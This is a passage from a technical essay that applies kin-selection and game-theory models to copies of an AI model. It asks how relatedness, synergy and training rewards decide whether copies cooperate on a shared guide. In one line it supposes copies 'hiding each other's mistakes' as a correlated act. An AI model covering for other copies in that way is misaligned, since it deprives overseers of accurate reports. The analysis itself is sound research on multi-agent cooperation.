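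Relatedness works here only by lowering the effective cost. If M is positive, dividing the gain function by M leaves its sign unchanged and gives the gain function for strangers whose cost is γ/M instead of γ. The effective cost of a chapter is 2 points at κ = 0.25 and 1.33 at κ = 0.5. The shape of the benefit curve doesn't change, so synergy alone decides whether the game can have a tipping point or a stable mixture. Relatedness can still lower the effective cost enough to produce a tipping point, as in the row for weaker synergy. Five copies with κ = 0.25 and a cost of 4 have the same threshold as five strangers with a cost of 2, so inferring κ from behaviour requires measuring the cost separately.

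Scaled relatedness can also be negative if neighbours compete strongly. For five copies, M reaches zero at κ = −0.25, and at or below that value no copy contributes at any positive cost.

### The case of unrelated players

With κ = 0 the formula reduces to one that Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, derived for strangers. In their model a fraction x of a very large population always cooperates and the rest always defect. Groups of N form at random, and x grows whenever cooperators have the higher average payoff. Benefits again follow the geometric form, with a first contribution worth b in total, shared equally among all N members. The threshold is:

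x* = [1 − (cN/b)^(1/(N−1))] / (1 − w)

This is the formula for z* with b/N in place of β, w in place of λ and c in place of γ. A chapter of the guide adds 1 point to each of five scores, so b = 5 and x* is again 0.83.

Hauert and colleagues match the four outcomes to familiar games. Defection dominates in the prisoner's dilemma. Coexistence corresponds to the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift and each would rather shovel than stay there, but would prefer the other to do it. Cooperation dominates in what biologists call by-product mutualism. Bistability corresponds to a coordination problem, in which the best choice is to do what the others do. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* gives the boundaries as two values of b/c. For groups of five with a synergy factor of 1.5, the game is bistable if b/c is between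 about 0.99 and 5. The guide's ratio of 1.25 is close to the lower boundary, which is why its threshold is so high without relatedness.

Dividing the benefit among the members changes the effect of group size. A shared file can serve ten copies as well as five, so in the table above each reader's benefit stayed at 1 point when the group doubled. If the same total had to be split ten ways, as a fixed computing budget would be, the threshold at κ = 0 would be 0.52 instead of 0.33. It would still be lower than with five copies, because ten contributors can build up more synergy. With only three copies to share the total, there would be no threshold and nobody would contribute. (One sentence in Hauert and colleagues' paper gives the effect of group size under synergy the other way round, but it contradicts the paper's own inequality.)

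In their model, if each cooperator's increment can take any value, a group of N can have up to N − 1 resting points between 0 and 1, alternately stable and unstable. A measured payoff table might therefore contain more than one tipping point.

### Bistable coexistence

Suppose the guide is useless until it has three chapters and then adds 12 points to every copy's score. Only the third chapter changes the scores, so fₖ = −4 for every k except 2, and f₂ = −4 + 12M. The probability that exactly two of the four others contribute is 6z²(1−z)², which peaks at z = 0.5. At κ = 0 the gain function is positive only between z ≈ 0.38 and z ≈ 0.62. If z starts below 0.38 it falls to zero, and if it starts above 0.38 it settles at 0.62, since beyond 0.62 a copy's chapter is too likely to be unnecessary.

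In this pattern, which Peña and colleagues call bistable coexistence, zero cooperation is stable, and above it lie an unstable threshold and a stable mixed level. Raising κ to 0.25 moves these two points apart, to 0.21 and 0.79. But even κ = 1 leaves a threshold at about 0.12, because a lone chapter helps nobody, however much weight the others' scores carry. No degree of relatedness removes the tipping point for an all-or-nothing good that needs several contributors.

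With geometric returns, the pattern cannot arise when everyone benefits, but it can when only non-contributors or only contributors can use the good. Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2015) call these "charity goods" and "club goods", respectively, in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in spatially structured populations*.

For a charity good the inclusive gain is:

fₖ = −γ − βₖ + κ(n − 1 − k)Δβₖ

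A contributor pays the cost and also gives up the benefit it would have received. When all the others contribute, nobody is left to benefit, so full contribution is unstable at any κ. Under positive synergy, each further contribution is worth more to each recipient, but there are fewer recipients. If synergy is strong enough, the inclusive gain first rises and then falls, which can produce both a threshold and a stable mixed level. For five copies, λ must exceed (1 + 4κ)/(3κ), which is at least 5/3 for κ up to 1, so the running example's λ of 1.5 is too low. With λ = 2, κ = 1 and a cost of 4.2 points, the threshold is about 0.055 and the stable mixed level is about 0.32.

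For a club good it is:

fₖ = −γ + βₖ₊₁ + κkΔβₖ

When k = 0, the last term disappears because a lone contributor has no fellow contributors to help. If a player gains nothing by contributing alone, relatedness cannot start cooperation from zero, although it can stabilise existing cooperation. The usual result is ordinary bistability. Bistable coexistence requires synergy so strongly negative that a player gains by joining a few contributors but not by joining many.

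Peña and colleagues compare all three types in groups of 20. These are the lowest non-negative values of κ at which some level of contribution is stable:

| Who benefits | Negative synergy (λ = 0.7, γ/β = 3.5) | Positive synergy (λ = 1.25, γ/β = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.132 | 0 |
| Only non-contributors | 0.185 | 0.548 |
| Only contributors | 0.699 | 0 |

A zero in the last column means that full contribution is stable without any relatedness, provided the population starts above the threshold. Bistable coexistence begins at the values 0.548 and 0.699. Just below them, only zero contribution is stable, and just above them, a threshold and a stable mixed level appear together at a z of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

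So a mistake about who benefits can reverse a prediction. At κ = 0.5, some contribution is stable in the first column if everyone benefits, but not if only contributors do. Smaller differences matter too, such as whether a copy learns from its own chapter. If it learns nothing from it, the guide's threshold at κ = 0.5 rises from 0.15 to 0.52, and at κ = 0.25 nobody contributes.

### What the calculation assumes

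The mutant's strategy must differ from everyone else's by an amount, δ, small enough for terms in δ² to be negligible, though payoffs can be large. This allows the calculation to use the binomial distribution and a single coefficient for pairs of players. Large jumps in behaviour can lead to different predictions. Suppose contributing a chapter took 6 points off a copy's score and κ were 1. The calculation then gives a threshold of about 0.09. But if whole groups of clones either always or never contributed, each copy in a contributing group would score 13.1875 − 6 ≈ 7.2 points, against 0 in the other groups. Selection would favour the contributors however rare they were, so there would be no threshold.

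Players also use mixed strategies, so each contributes with some probability, independently of the others. Copies with nearly the same prompt and little randomness in their outputs might instead all make the same choice. The number of other contributors would then usually be 0 or 4, and the binomial average would give too much weight to the numbers in between.

A third assumption is that κ depends on the structure of the population, such as group size and migration, not on z or the payoffs. Some traits violate this assumption. In a model that Wild and West use, for example, offspring may leave the group they were born in, and relatedness within groups depends on how many leave. A shared guide might have a similar effect on copies, because all its readers would have the same text in their histories.

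Finally, Peña and colleagues assume that the population stays nearly uniform because each successful mutant takes over before the next one appears. This rules out a lasting split into specialists, like the one in the river game, where one copy cleaned and another only ate. Whether any of these assumptions suits AI models depends on the process that changes their behaviour.

### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

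The condition G(z) > 0 can be written as κB(z) > C(z), where B is the average indirect gain and C is the average direct loss. This has the form of Hamilton's rule, except that B and C change with z. For the guide at κ = 0.25, B is 4 and C is 3 when nobody contributes, so the rule fails. With the same guide and the same κ, the rule holds when everyone contributes, because B is then 20.25 and C is about −1.06, which means that contributing brings a direct gain.

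Critics argue that if b and c change with the make-up of the population, as they do here, the fitted model has left something out. They mainly object to the version of Hamilton's rule that is always true because b and c are statistical averages. Researchers calculate these by the regression method, as the slopes of a straight line fitted to data on reproductive success. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) shows that a cruder rule with no benefit term, "0 > c", is also always true if c is calculated the same way, so being always true is no reason to prefer Hamilton's version.

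As a remedy, van Veelen proposes a family of nested rules, with a term for each feature that matters. For pairs with synergy, the rule is r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c. Here b₀₁ is the ordinary benefit and r₀₁ is ordinary relatedness, r. The extra benefit when both partners cooperate is b₁₁, with coefficient r₁₁ = (1 − r)p̄ + r, where p̄ is the frequency of the gene for cooperating. The costs and benefits are now constants, and the dependence on frequency is explicit in r₁₁.

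The mathematician Benjamin Allen writes in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025) that the regression method yields no new predictions, because researchers must know how the trait's frequency changed before they can fit the line. The same is true of van Veelen's rule, but Allen sees an advantage in that rule because its parameters describe the interaction meaningfully. *The inclusive fitness controversy* adds that the regression version covers every case of natural selection, even those with r = 0, so what it explains about social behaviour is open to debate.

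This criticism would apply to a researcher who measured C and B in a group with few contributors and then treated them as constants. It is much weaker against the gain function, because the payoffs and κ are inputs fixed before anyone observes the outcome, and they determine how C and B change with z.

Critics of the general claim have found that the rule works under conditions close to Peña and colleagues' assumptions. Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Inclusive Fitness*, define costs and benefits by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the individual had acted differently. With that definition, the rule holds in a population of distinct types only if there are "equal gains from switching", meaning that a player gains or loses the same amount by switching whatever its partner does. In a nearly uniform population that changes gradually, fitness only needs to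 be approximately linear over small changes. The guide fails the first condition but meets the second. Failures are difficult to test for in nature because, as *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* notes, selection may carry a population out of the region where the rule is wrong, leaving no violation at equilibrium.

*Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* concedes that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects are strictly non-additive, but argues for keeping it as an approximation. Wild and West add that evolution usually proceeds by small steps, and that effects become small near an optimum anyway. This defence is reasonable for termites, but it holds for copies of a model only if the process that changes them also works in small steps.

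Wild and West also show how to include synergy in the rule. When two players both cooperate, each gets b − c plus a bonus d. Without the terms for local competition, their condition is:

−(c − d/2) + r(b + d/2) > 0

Wild and West split the bonus, d, equally between the player and its partner. In their model, cooperation is more common than non-cooperation in the long run if −c + rb + (1 + r)d/2 > 0. For the same game, Peña and colleagues' method gives G(z) = −c + κb + (1 + κ)dz, which equals the left side of that inequality when z = ½ and κ = r. If the game is bistable, Wild and West's condition therefore holds exactly when the threshold is below one half. A two-player game with a threshold of 0.4 meets the condition, but a population that starts at z = 0.3 will still move towards zero.

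## Step three: find a number for relatedness among copies

The gain function needs a value for κ, and a prediction about five real copies depends heavily on which value is right. In the running example, raising κ from 0 to 0.75 removes the helping threshold altogether. Biologists can often start from a pedigree. Copies have no pedigree, and their identical weights make κ = 1 a tempting guess. (The calculations below that use the guide are new ones, made by applying the published formulas to invented numbers.)

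### Why identical weights give no number

Relatedness measures how similar a pair is relative to the population around it. In a population made of a single model, any two members match, so Q and Q̄ in the formula r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄) are both 1, and r is zero divided by zero. The regression version is undefined too, because the weights don't vary. Relatedness therefore can't be set to 1 or 0 and remains undefined until something in the population varies.

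A second model supplies some variation, but r then depends on how the groups form. Suppose 99% of all copies run model A and 1% run model B. If every group contains only one model, then Q = 1 and r = 1. If groups form at random, then Q = Q̄ and r = 0. Yet a group of five copies of A is the same in both cases. In the first case, retiring the last copy of B makes r undefined without changing anything about the copies of A.

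Even with plenty of variation, one population can have several relatednesses at once. *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags* (Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, 2004) describes a simulation of 2,000 agents on a grid. Each agent inherited one of four visible tags and two separate rules, one for whether to help neighbours with the same tag and one for neighbours with a different tag. Helping lowered the helper's chance of reproducing by 0.01 and raised the neighbour's by 0.03. Offspring settled near their parents. After 2,000 periods, relatedness was 0.33 for the rule about same-tag neighbours, −0.05 for the rule about different-tag neighbours and 0.22 for the tag itself. Relatedness for the same-tag rule had been as high as 0.63 after 25 generations, then fell as clusters of same-tag agents grew, and it settled near the cost-benefit ratio of one third. So relatedness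 has to be measured for a particular act, on particular occasions, at a particular time. Two copies could have one value for writing guides and a very different one for hiding each other's mistakes.

### Correlation of behaviour

Copies of one model have the same weights, but their behaviour varies, partly because a model usually picks its words with some randomness. An observer can therefore measure how the copies' behaviour varies together.

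Suppose half of all groups have a prompt under which each copy contributes with probability 0.9, and the other half have a prompt under which the probability is 0.1. Given the prompt, copies choose independently. Overall, a copy contributes half the time, so the variance of its yes-or-no choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Groupmates share a prompt, so their probabilities are both 0.4 above the average or both 0.4 below it, and the covariance of their choices is 0.4² = 0.16. The within-group correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. This equals the difference between how often a contributor's groupmate contributes (82%) and how often a non-contributor's groupmate does (18%).

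If each copy instead draws its prompt separately, the correlation falls to 0, although the weights are the same. Five different models that shared a prompt would still have a correlation of 0.64 if they happened to react to the two prompts in the same way. In this example the correlation measures shared prompts, and shared weights matter only because they make the copies react alike.

Random sampling also lowers the figure. In groups with a common prompt, all five copies have exactly the same probability of contributing, so the correlation between their probabilities is 1. The correlation between their choices is lower only because each copy makes its own random draw. In an extreme case, two forks (sessions with the same history up to the moment of choice) contribute with probability 0.5 in every situation. Their choices are uncorrelated, even though their strategies are identical. The gain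 function depends on changes in z, which is a probability, so κ corresponds to how well one copy's probability predicts another's, which correlations between single choices understate.

### Acting on a correlation

In the linear guide game from the beginning, contributing always lowers a copy's own score by 2 points. When groups have the two prompts just described, contributors have an average of 3.28 contributing groupmates and score 1.28, while non-contributors have an average of 0.72 and score 0.72. Contributors therefore score 0.56 points more than non-contributors, which is −2 + 4 × 0.64, even though each contributor would have scored 2 points higher by not writing its chapter.

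Philosophers disagree about which of these two facts should guide a choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, and one copy's decision does not cause another's. Under evidential decision theory, an agent compares the outcomes it can expect given each choice, taking into account what that choice indicates about what others will do. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) applies both theories to an AI system facing a near-copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Evidential reasoning favours cooperating, because the near-copy will probably cooperate if the system does, and the system prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Causal reasoning favours defecting, because defection gives the system a better outcome whatever the near-copy does. The dispute dates back to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick and remains open.

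Copies that reason causally can still write the guide. In the running example, the fifth chapter raises its writer's own score, so a copy that expects the other four to contribute has a purely causal reason to join them. But causal reasoning cannot get the five copies out of a state in which none of them contributes.

In the 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter gave the evidential argument its best-known form, which he called superrationality. Players in identical positions who reason equally well will reach the same conclusion, so each should choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it. In the running example, each copy should contribute, since five contributors score 9.19 points each and five non-contributors score nothing. Sometimes the best common choice is to act at random. If the chapters overlap, as in the earlier example with λ = 0.7, the superrational plan is for each copy to write a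 chapter with probability of about 0.18, which is the resting point at κ = 1.

Even a copy that accepts evidential reasoning cannot simply use 0.64, because it has read its prompt. Once the prompt is known, the groupmates' choices are independent, and the copy's own decision adds no further evidence about theirs. For the decision to be evidence, the copies must share something that none of them knows yet, such as where their common line of reasoning will lead. Forks share nearly all of that reasoning. The evidential argument is strongest when the same reasoning always ends in the same choice, but a log of past sessions then contains no variation, and the correlation is again zero over zero.

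Knowing that copies share weights also doesn't tell us which decision theory they follow. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common kind of trial-and-error learner behaved more like a causal reasoner, and other work on training methods that lead models to behave more like evidential reasoners.

One way of cooperating based on similarity avoids the philosophical dispute. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), two owners each submit a policy to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before acting, each policy receives one number, a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ. In the simplest example, each owner chooses only a threshold, and the policy cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both owners submit a threshold of 1, both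 policies always cooperate.

If an owner lowers the threshold by a small amount x, their policy becomes stricter by x and is also shown a gap of x, so it defects with probability 2x. The other policy is shown the same gap and defects with probability x. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player G points, so the owner saves 2x points and loses Gx. Lowering the threshold therefore does not benefit the owner if G is at least 2, which is the condition that Oesterheld and colleagues prove. They do not connect it with biology, but it is Hamilton's rule with a coefficient of one half, since when one policy cooperates less, the other reduces its cooperation by half as much. An owner who reasons causally can rely on this link because the submitted threshold changes the gap that the other policy is shown.

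Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that with a suitable measure of difference, this arrangement can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. But policies that started at random and learned by taking turns adapting to each other generally ended in mutual defection. They reached partial cooperation only after pretraining that rewarded cooperating with copies and defecting against random opponents.

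### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn the evidential argument into an equilibrium concept with an adjustable number in it. They call the number b. It is the probability that an agent assigns to a co-player changing its strategy in the same way, if the agent changes its own. (This b, the similarity score, has nothing to do with the benefit in Hamilton's rule.) Suppose everyone plays strategy s. That is a b-similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

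u(s; s, …, s) ≥ u(s′; σ, …, σ), where σ = bs′ + (1 − b)s

The first entry in each bracket is the agent's own strategy, and the rest are its co-players'. On the right, each co-player switches to s′ with probability b and otherwise stays with s. At b = 0 no co-player switches, which gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. At b = 1 they all switch, so the only equilibria are the strategies that are best when all players use them, as in superrationality.

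In the linear guide game, switching to contributing changes a copy's expected score by −2 + 4b, so cooperation requires b > 1/2. Kundu and colleagues find the same cutoff in their own three-player linear game, which has a multiplier of 1.5. They think the concept requires some evidential reasoning, since a strict causal reasoner will defect in a prisoner's dilemma at any b. They offer it as a description of how some language models reason and leave open whether an ideally rational agent would reason the same way.

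A pairwise score close to 1 gives a weaker guarantee in a larger group. Kundu and colleagues prove that in equilibrium a player's payoff falls short of the best common outcome by at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹), where R is the range of the player's possible payoffs. With five copies and b = 0.9, the chance that all four others follow is 0.66, so the bound allows a shortfall of about a third of the range. They also give a three-action game, similar to rock-paper-scissors, that has no equilibrium of this kind for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

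What connects b with κ? Neither Kundu and colleagues nor Peña and colleagues make the comparison, but the derivation is short. Let everyone contribute with probability z, and let one copy consider z + δ, with δ tiny. It expects each co-player to contribute with probability z + bδ. Its own change alters its score by −C(z)δ, where −C(z) is the average direct gain from the previous step. A change of bδ by all four co-players alters its score by bB(z)δ. B(z) was defined there as what one copy's switch does for the other four, but in a symmetric game that equals what switches by the other four do for one copy. Terms in δ² are negligible, so the total is:

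δ[−C(z) + bB(z)]

This is δG(z) with κ = b. Among small changes of strategy, a copy that expects others to follow with probability b prefers the ones that selection favors at a scaled relatedness of b. The earlier warning applies here too, since using b both as the probability that others will follow and as the weight on their scores would count the same relatedness twice.

The two calculations can give different answers for large changes. In the running example with γ = 4, the gain function gives G(0) = −3 + 4κ, so a state with no contributors resists small changes when κ is below 0.75. A copy considering a switch from never contributing to always contributing expects to gain 3(1 + b/2)⁴ − 6 points, which is positive when b exceeds about 0.38. (The helping threshold at κ = 0.25 is also 0.38, but only by coincidence.) At a similarity of 0.5, copies that consider the whole switch at once would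 start writing the guide, while a process that moves in small steps from zero would stay there.

The equilibrium concept also leaves out the tipping point. With positive synergy and any b above 0, a copy at the helping threshold does slightly better by moving in either direction along with its likely followers, so the threshold is not a similarity equilibrium. Checking for equilibria shows where a group could settle, but finding which starting points lead there still requires the gain function.

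### Homo moralis

Economists arrived at almost the same formula while asking which preferences evolution favours. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied people who interact in pairs and do not know each other's preferences. The preferences that prove stable combine selfishness with a concern for "the right thing to do", meaning what would give the best payoff if everyone did it. The combination can be written as

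(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y. The stable weight equals the degree of assortativity in the matching, that is, how strongly people tend to meet their own type.

In larger groups, the single weight becomes a list of weights, which Alger and Weibull (2016) call a morality profile in *Evolution and Kantian morality*. In a group of n, a homo moralis imagines her strategy replacing those of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 of the others, and averages the resulting payoffs using these weights. The profile is stable if each weight equals the probability that a rare mutant's group contains that number of other mutants. A population with this profile already does what would be best for a rare mutant that meets its own kind that often, so the mutant can't gain by behaving differently.

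If the types of a mutant's groupmates are independent of each other, a single number σ describes the whole profile. An evolutionarily stable strategy strictly between the extremes must then satisfy

π₁ + σ(n − 1)πₙ = 0

where π₁ is the effect on a player's payoff of a small change in its own strategy and πₙ the effect of the same change by one co-player. In the notation used for the guide this is G(z) = 0 with κ = σ.

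Alger and Weibull's definition of σ also avoids the zero-variance problem. σ is the probability that a resident's groupmate is a resident minus the probability that a mutant's groupmate is a resident, in the limit as mutants become vanishingly rare. This gives a number even for a population that is uniform today, as long as someone can specify how a new variant would be distributed. Suppose a developer tries out a modified version of a model on 1% of sessions. The value of σ depends on how the developer chooses those sessions, even though the current copies have identical weights either way. If it picks sessions at random, the modified copies almost never work together, and σ is about 0. If it switches whole teams at once, every groupmate of a modified copy is also modified, and σ is 1.

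The weight in homo moralis means something different from b, even where the two give the same numbers. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) calls the weight "a preference parameter, not a belief". A homo moralis considers what would happen if each other person independently switched to her strategy with probability κ, but she does not expect anyone to imitate her. An experimenter could separate the two by telling a copy of a model that its four groupmates run on an unrelated model. This should lower b but would not affect a preference of this kind.

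Homo moralis also differs from an altruist, who takes the others' behaviour as given and adds their payoffs, weighted by κ, to her own. In the running example, with nobody contributing yet and a weight of 0.25, an altruistic copy adds its own loss of 3 points to a gain of 1 point for each of the others, multiplied by 0.25, and gets −2. A homo moralis imagines that some of the others might write chapters too, which would make its own chapter more valuable, and gets −1.19. Neither contributes at this weight, but at 0.5 the homo moralis does and the altruistic copy still doesn't.

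### Why one number is not enough for curved payoffs

The figure of −1.19 assumes that the four co-players follow independently. Kundu and colleagues build this assumption into their definition, as do Fosgerau and Weibull. Copies that share a prompt and most of their reasoning might instead all follow or all stay put. In the table below, each co-player follows with probability 0.25 in both cases.

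| Copies that follow | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the copy that switches | −3 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 4.125 | 9.1875 |
| Probability if each follows independently | 0.316 | 0.422 | 0.211 | 0.047 | 0.004 |
| Probability if all follow or none does | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A copy scores 0 when nobody contributes, so these scores are also its gains from switching. The average gain is −1.19 if the others follow independently and +0.05 if either all of them follow or none do. The expected number of followers is 1 in both cases, and the pairwise probabilities are also the same, but the gain changes sign. If exactly one co-player always followed, with each equally likely to be the one, the average gain would be −1.5.

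In the linear game, all three patterns would give the same result, because each follower adds the same amount and only the average number of followers counts. With positive synergy it is better for the followers to come all at once, and with negative synergy it is worse. For example, with overlapping chapters (λ = 0.7), the copy that switches loses about 2.37 points if the others follow independently and 2.56 if they follow as a block. The pattern matters even more for an all-or-nothing good. If the guide is useless until it has three chapters and then gives everyone 12 points, a copy that switches loses 1 point on average when the others follow as a block. If instead exactly two of them followed half of the time and nobody followed otherwise, it would gain 2 points on average, even though the pairwise probability is still 0.25.

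Biologists have the same difficulty with games between relatives. *Inclusive and personal fitness in synergistic evolutionary games on graphs* (2013) describes how ordinary relatedness comes from covariances between two individuals, cov(x₀, xᵢ), when fitness is a linear function of everyone's traits. Non-linear models also need terms such as cov(x₀, xᵢxⱼ), which measures how one individual's trait varies with the product of two others' traits. Hisashi Ohtsuki and others had already found that these terms are harder to calculate and interpret. For five copies, a complete description needs the probability of each number of followers from 0 to 4. That takes four independent numbers, as does Alger and Weibull's morality profile.

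Peña and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tiny changes in strategy. The chance that two followers both write an extra chapter is then negligible, so it does not matter whether followers come singly or in blocks. One number may be enough for copies that change their minds in small steps, or for training that adjusts probabilities gradually, but it is not enough for a copy that decides outright whether to join a scheme.

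### Estimating the coefficient from logs

Someone with records of many groups can estimate the coefficient as follows.

1. Fix the act and the occasions. Count only sessions in which a copy could have written a chapter and had to decide before seeing whether the others had.
2. Choose the population, which should contain all the groups among which the process of change will select, reward or compare.
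3. List every ordered pair of groupmates. Take the share of contributors' groupmates that contribute, and subtract the share of non-contributors' groupmates that do.
4. Repeat step 3 separately for groups with the same prompt and task.
5. Tabulate how many others contribute when a copy does and when it does not, and compare the result with what independent choices would give.
6. Where possible, run each copy many times from the same starting point to estimate its probability of contributing, and correlate those probabilities instead of single choices.

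Suppose a company has logs from 100 groups of five copies. In 50 groups the prompt recommended shared files, and 40 of those groups had five contributors and ten had four. In the other 50 the prompt advised against shared files, and 40 groups had no contributors and ten had one.

| Groups included | Contributors' groupmates that contribute | Non-contributors' groupmates that contribute | Coefficient |
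|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 92% | 8% | 0.84 |
| Prompt recommends sharing | 96% | 100% | −0.04 |
| Prompt advises against it | 0% | 4% | −0.04 |

The prompt accounts for the whole correlation, because within each half the numbers of contributors are close to what independent choices would produce. Which row to use depends on what is going to change. A copy that deliberates after reading its prompt has no evidence here that others would follow it. But if the company keeps whichever prompt earns more and always gives it to whole groups, the prompt is what spreads, and its coefficient is 1 because groupmates always share it.

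The easiest mistake is to report how often copies agree as their relatedness. Two copies that each contribute 95% of the time, independently, will agree about 90% of the time, but their relatedness coefficient is 0. Kundu and colleagues computed similarity scores for five different language models, mostly from how often their answers to benchmark questions matched. Apart from one very difficult exam, the scores ranged from 62% to 99%, and they depended more on the benchmark than on which two models were compared. These scores include chance agreement, and they concern exam questions and moral dilemmas, not contributions to a guide.

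A percentage is also ambiguous unless we know what the other copy does when it doesn't match. In Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Some models they tested interpreted "60% similar" to mean that the co-player would copy their choice 60% of the time and otherwise play its own best strategy, which is to defect. Cooperation then has the higher expected payoff if the score is above 50%. A few assumed the co-player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which raises the cutoff to 75%. Both cutoffs correspond to the same coefficient, because at each one the other copy is 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector (50% versus 0% in the first case, 75% versus 25% in the second).

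A different error can arise when copies can see each other's files. If the second writer starts because it has read the first writer's chapter, their decisions are correlated in the log, but only because one copy responded to the other. Such responses may be important, since they could carry a group over a threshold. However, the formula for z* assumes simultaneous decisions, and these responses do not show that copies deciding simultaneously would decide alike.

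The 100 groups above contain 2,000 ordered pairs, but pairs from the same group are not independent, so the estimate is only as certain as one from 100 observations. If nearly all copies contribute, or nearly none do, the estimate depends on the few that act differently from the rest.

A well-measured correlation may still differ from κ, because κ takes account of competition between neighbours. Peña and colleagues give a formula for a standard model in which groups of N adults live on separate islands, a fraction m of offspring migrate, and each adult survives to the next round with probability s:

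κ = 2s(1 − m) / (N[2 − m(1 − s)] + 2(1 − m)s)

If no adult survives (s = 0), then κ = 0 however closely related the neighbours are, because the relatives who receive help compete with the helper's own offspring for the same places. Copies graded against their own groupmates could be in a similar position. A correlation of 0.84 in their behaviour would then be much higher than the weight they place on each other's scores.

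Inferring κ from cooperation is also risky because people with a positive κ can behave exactly as selfish people would. In Fosgerau and Weibull's market, consumers with some moral concern decide whether to buy goods that harm the environment. If a tax equals the harm and everyone knows that the revenue returns to the public, these consumers buy the same goods as selfish ones, because a purchase no longer does others any net harm. An observer who looked only at purchases would estimate their κ as zero. Similarly, five copies may have a high κ and still leave a guide unwritten because it was not worth writing.

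## Step four: identify what takes the place of reproduction

The analogy between copies and relatives fails mainly because a copy's score does not change later behaviour by itself. An animal's gain in fitness does, because fitness counts offspring and offspring inherit the genes behind the behaviour. A copy of a model has no offspring, and so no fitness of its own. If it finishes its session 10 points ahead of the others, the next session will still start from the same weights unless some process uses the score to change them.

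A developer may train the model's weights on the scores. Developers and users may also keep one model and drop another, and a copy may change its behaviour during a session. The other copies' scores count differently under these processes, so the same five copies could have a κ of 1 under one process and −1/4 under another.

The derivations of κ below are new and have not been published. They assume that copies choose simultaneously, that their random draws are independent once their prompts are fixed, and that each update to the weights is small. They leave out refinements such as dividing rewards by their spread.

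### Training on each copy's own score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. The training algorithm then makes an act more likely if it earned more than a baseline, and less likely if it earned less. The baseline is often the average reward of other attempts at the same task.

Suppose a developer trains the model behind the guide on each copy's own score, with a baseline from separate groups. The algorithm in effect compares copies that contributed with copies that did not:

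expected update ∝ E[own score | contributes] − E[own score | does not] = −C(z)

−C(z) is the average direct gain from step two. Writing a chapter also raises the other four copies' scores, but the algorithm credits that increase to whatever those four were doing at the time, whether or not they were writing chapters, so on average the increase encourages neither writing a chapter nor the alternative. The update is therefore the gain function with κ = 0.

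This is surprising, because the copies share weights and any update changes all five. In the running example (γ = 4) at z = 0.5, contributing lowers a copy's own expected score by about 1.56 points and raises the combined expected score of the other four by about 9.77. If all five became one percentage point more likely to contribute, each copy's expected score would rise by about 0.08 points. Yet training each copy on its own score makes them all less likely to contribute, which lowers the average of the reward used in training.

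Shared weights make the copies change together, but they don't make the copies' random draws match, and the algorithm learns from the draws. The correlation of 0.64 from shared prompts in step three doesn't help either, because the expected update compares only acts taken under the same prompt. If the draws were correlated, say because the developer gave all five copies the same random seed, that correlation would take the place of κ in a linear game.

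Experiments with language models agree with the prediction for κ = 0. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models through play against current or earlier versions of themselves. The games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name and action labels disguised, and two games about dividing items, one of which allowed messages. Each player's baseline came from other games, so κ was 0. The models tended to cooperate at first, but their rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games.

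Players in a repeated game can also cooperate by reciprocating, which does not require a positive κ, but ordinary training did not produce reciprocity. Piche and colleagues got cooperation by multiplying the co-player's gain by a factor that depends on how well the learner has recently done, and adding the result to the update. In effect, κ is then positive after good rounds for the learner and negative after bad ones. Models trained this way earned more in total and still resisted exploitation by greedy players.

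A team task shows the same problem more starkly. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four copies of a small language model a private number. A team succeeded if at least one copy returned all four numbers in ascending order, so sending a number helped only the other copies. Teams succeeded 93% of the time after training on a shared reward, but 13% of the time when each copy earned a reward only for its own correct list. Under individual reward, more and more copies read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and eventually many did not send theirs at all.

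In Jha and colleagues' other task, a search for the exit from a tree of rooms, individual reward worked about as well as shared reward. They explain that reports from teammates help each copy find the exit itself. This explains why copies would read messages, but less clearly why they would send them, because only the first copy to reach the exit earned a reward, and its arrival ended the search. Earlier training may also have mattered, since the searchers had first trained on demonstrations that included helpful messages, while the copies with numbers had not. With only one training run per condition, the experiment cannot settle this.

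### Sharing the reward

Now suppose the developer gives every copy the sum of all five scores. The comparison between contributing and not contributing then includes what a chapter adds to the other four scores, so the expected update is proportional to −C(z) + B(z), and κ = 1. Using the group's average instead of its sum changes only the size of the update. In the running example, a first chapter costs 4 points and adds 5 to the group's total, so contribution rises from any positive starting point. Forum users suspected that this kind of reward was behind the Hugging Face incident.

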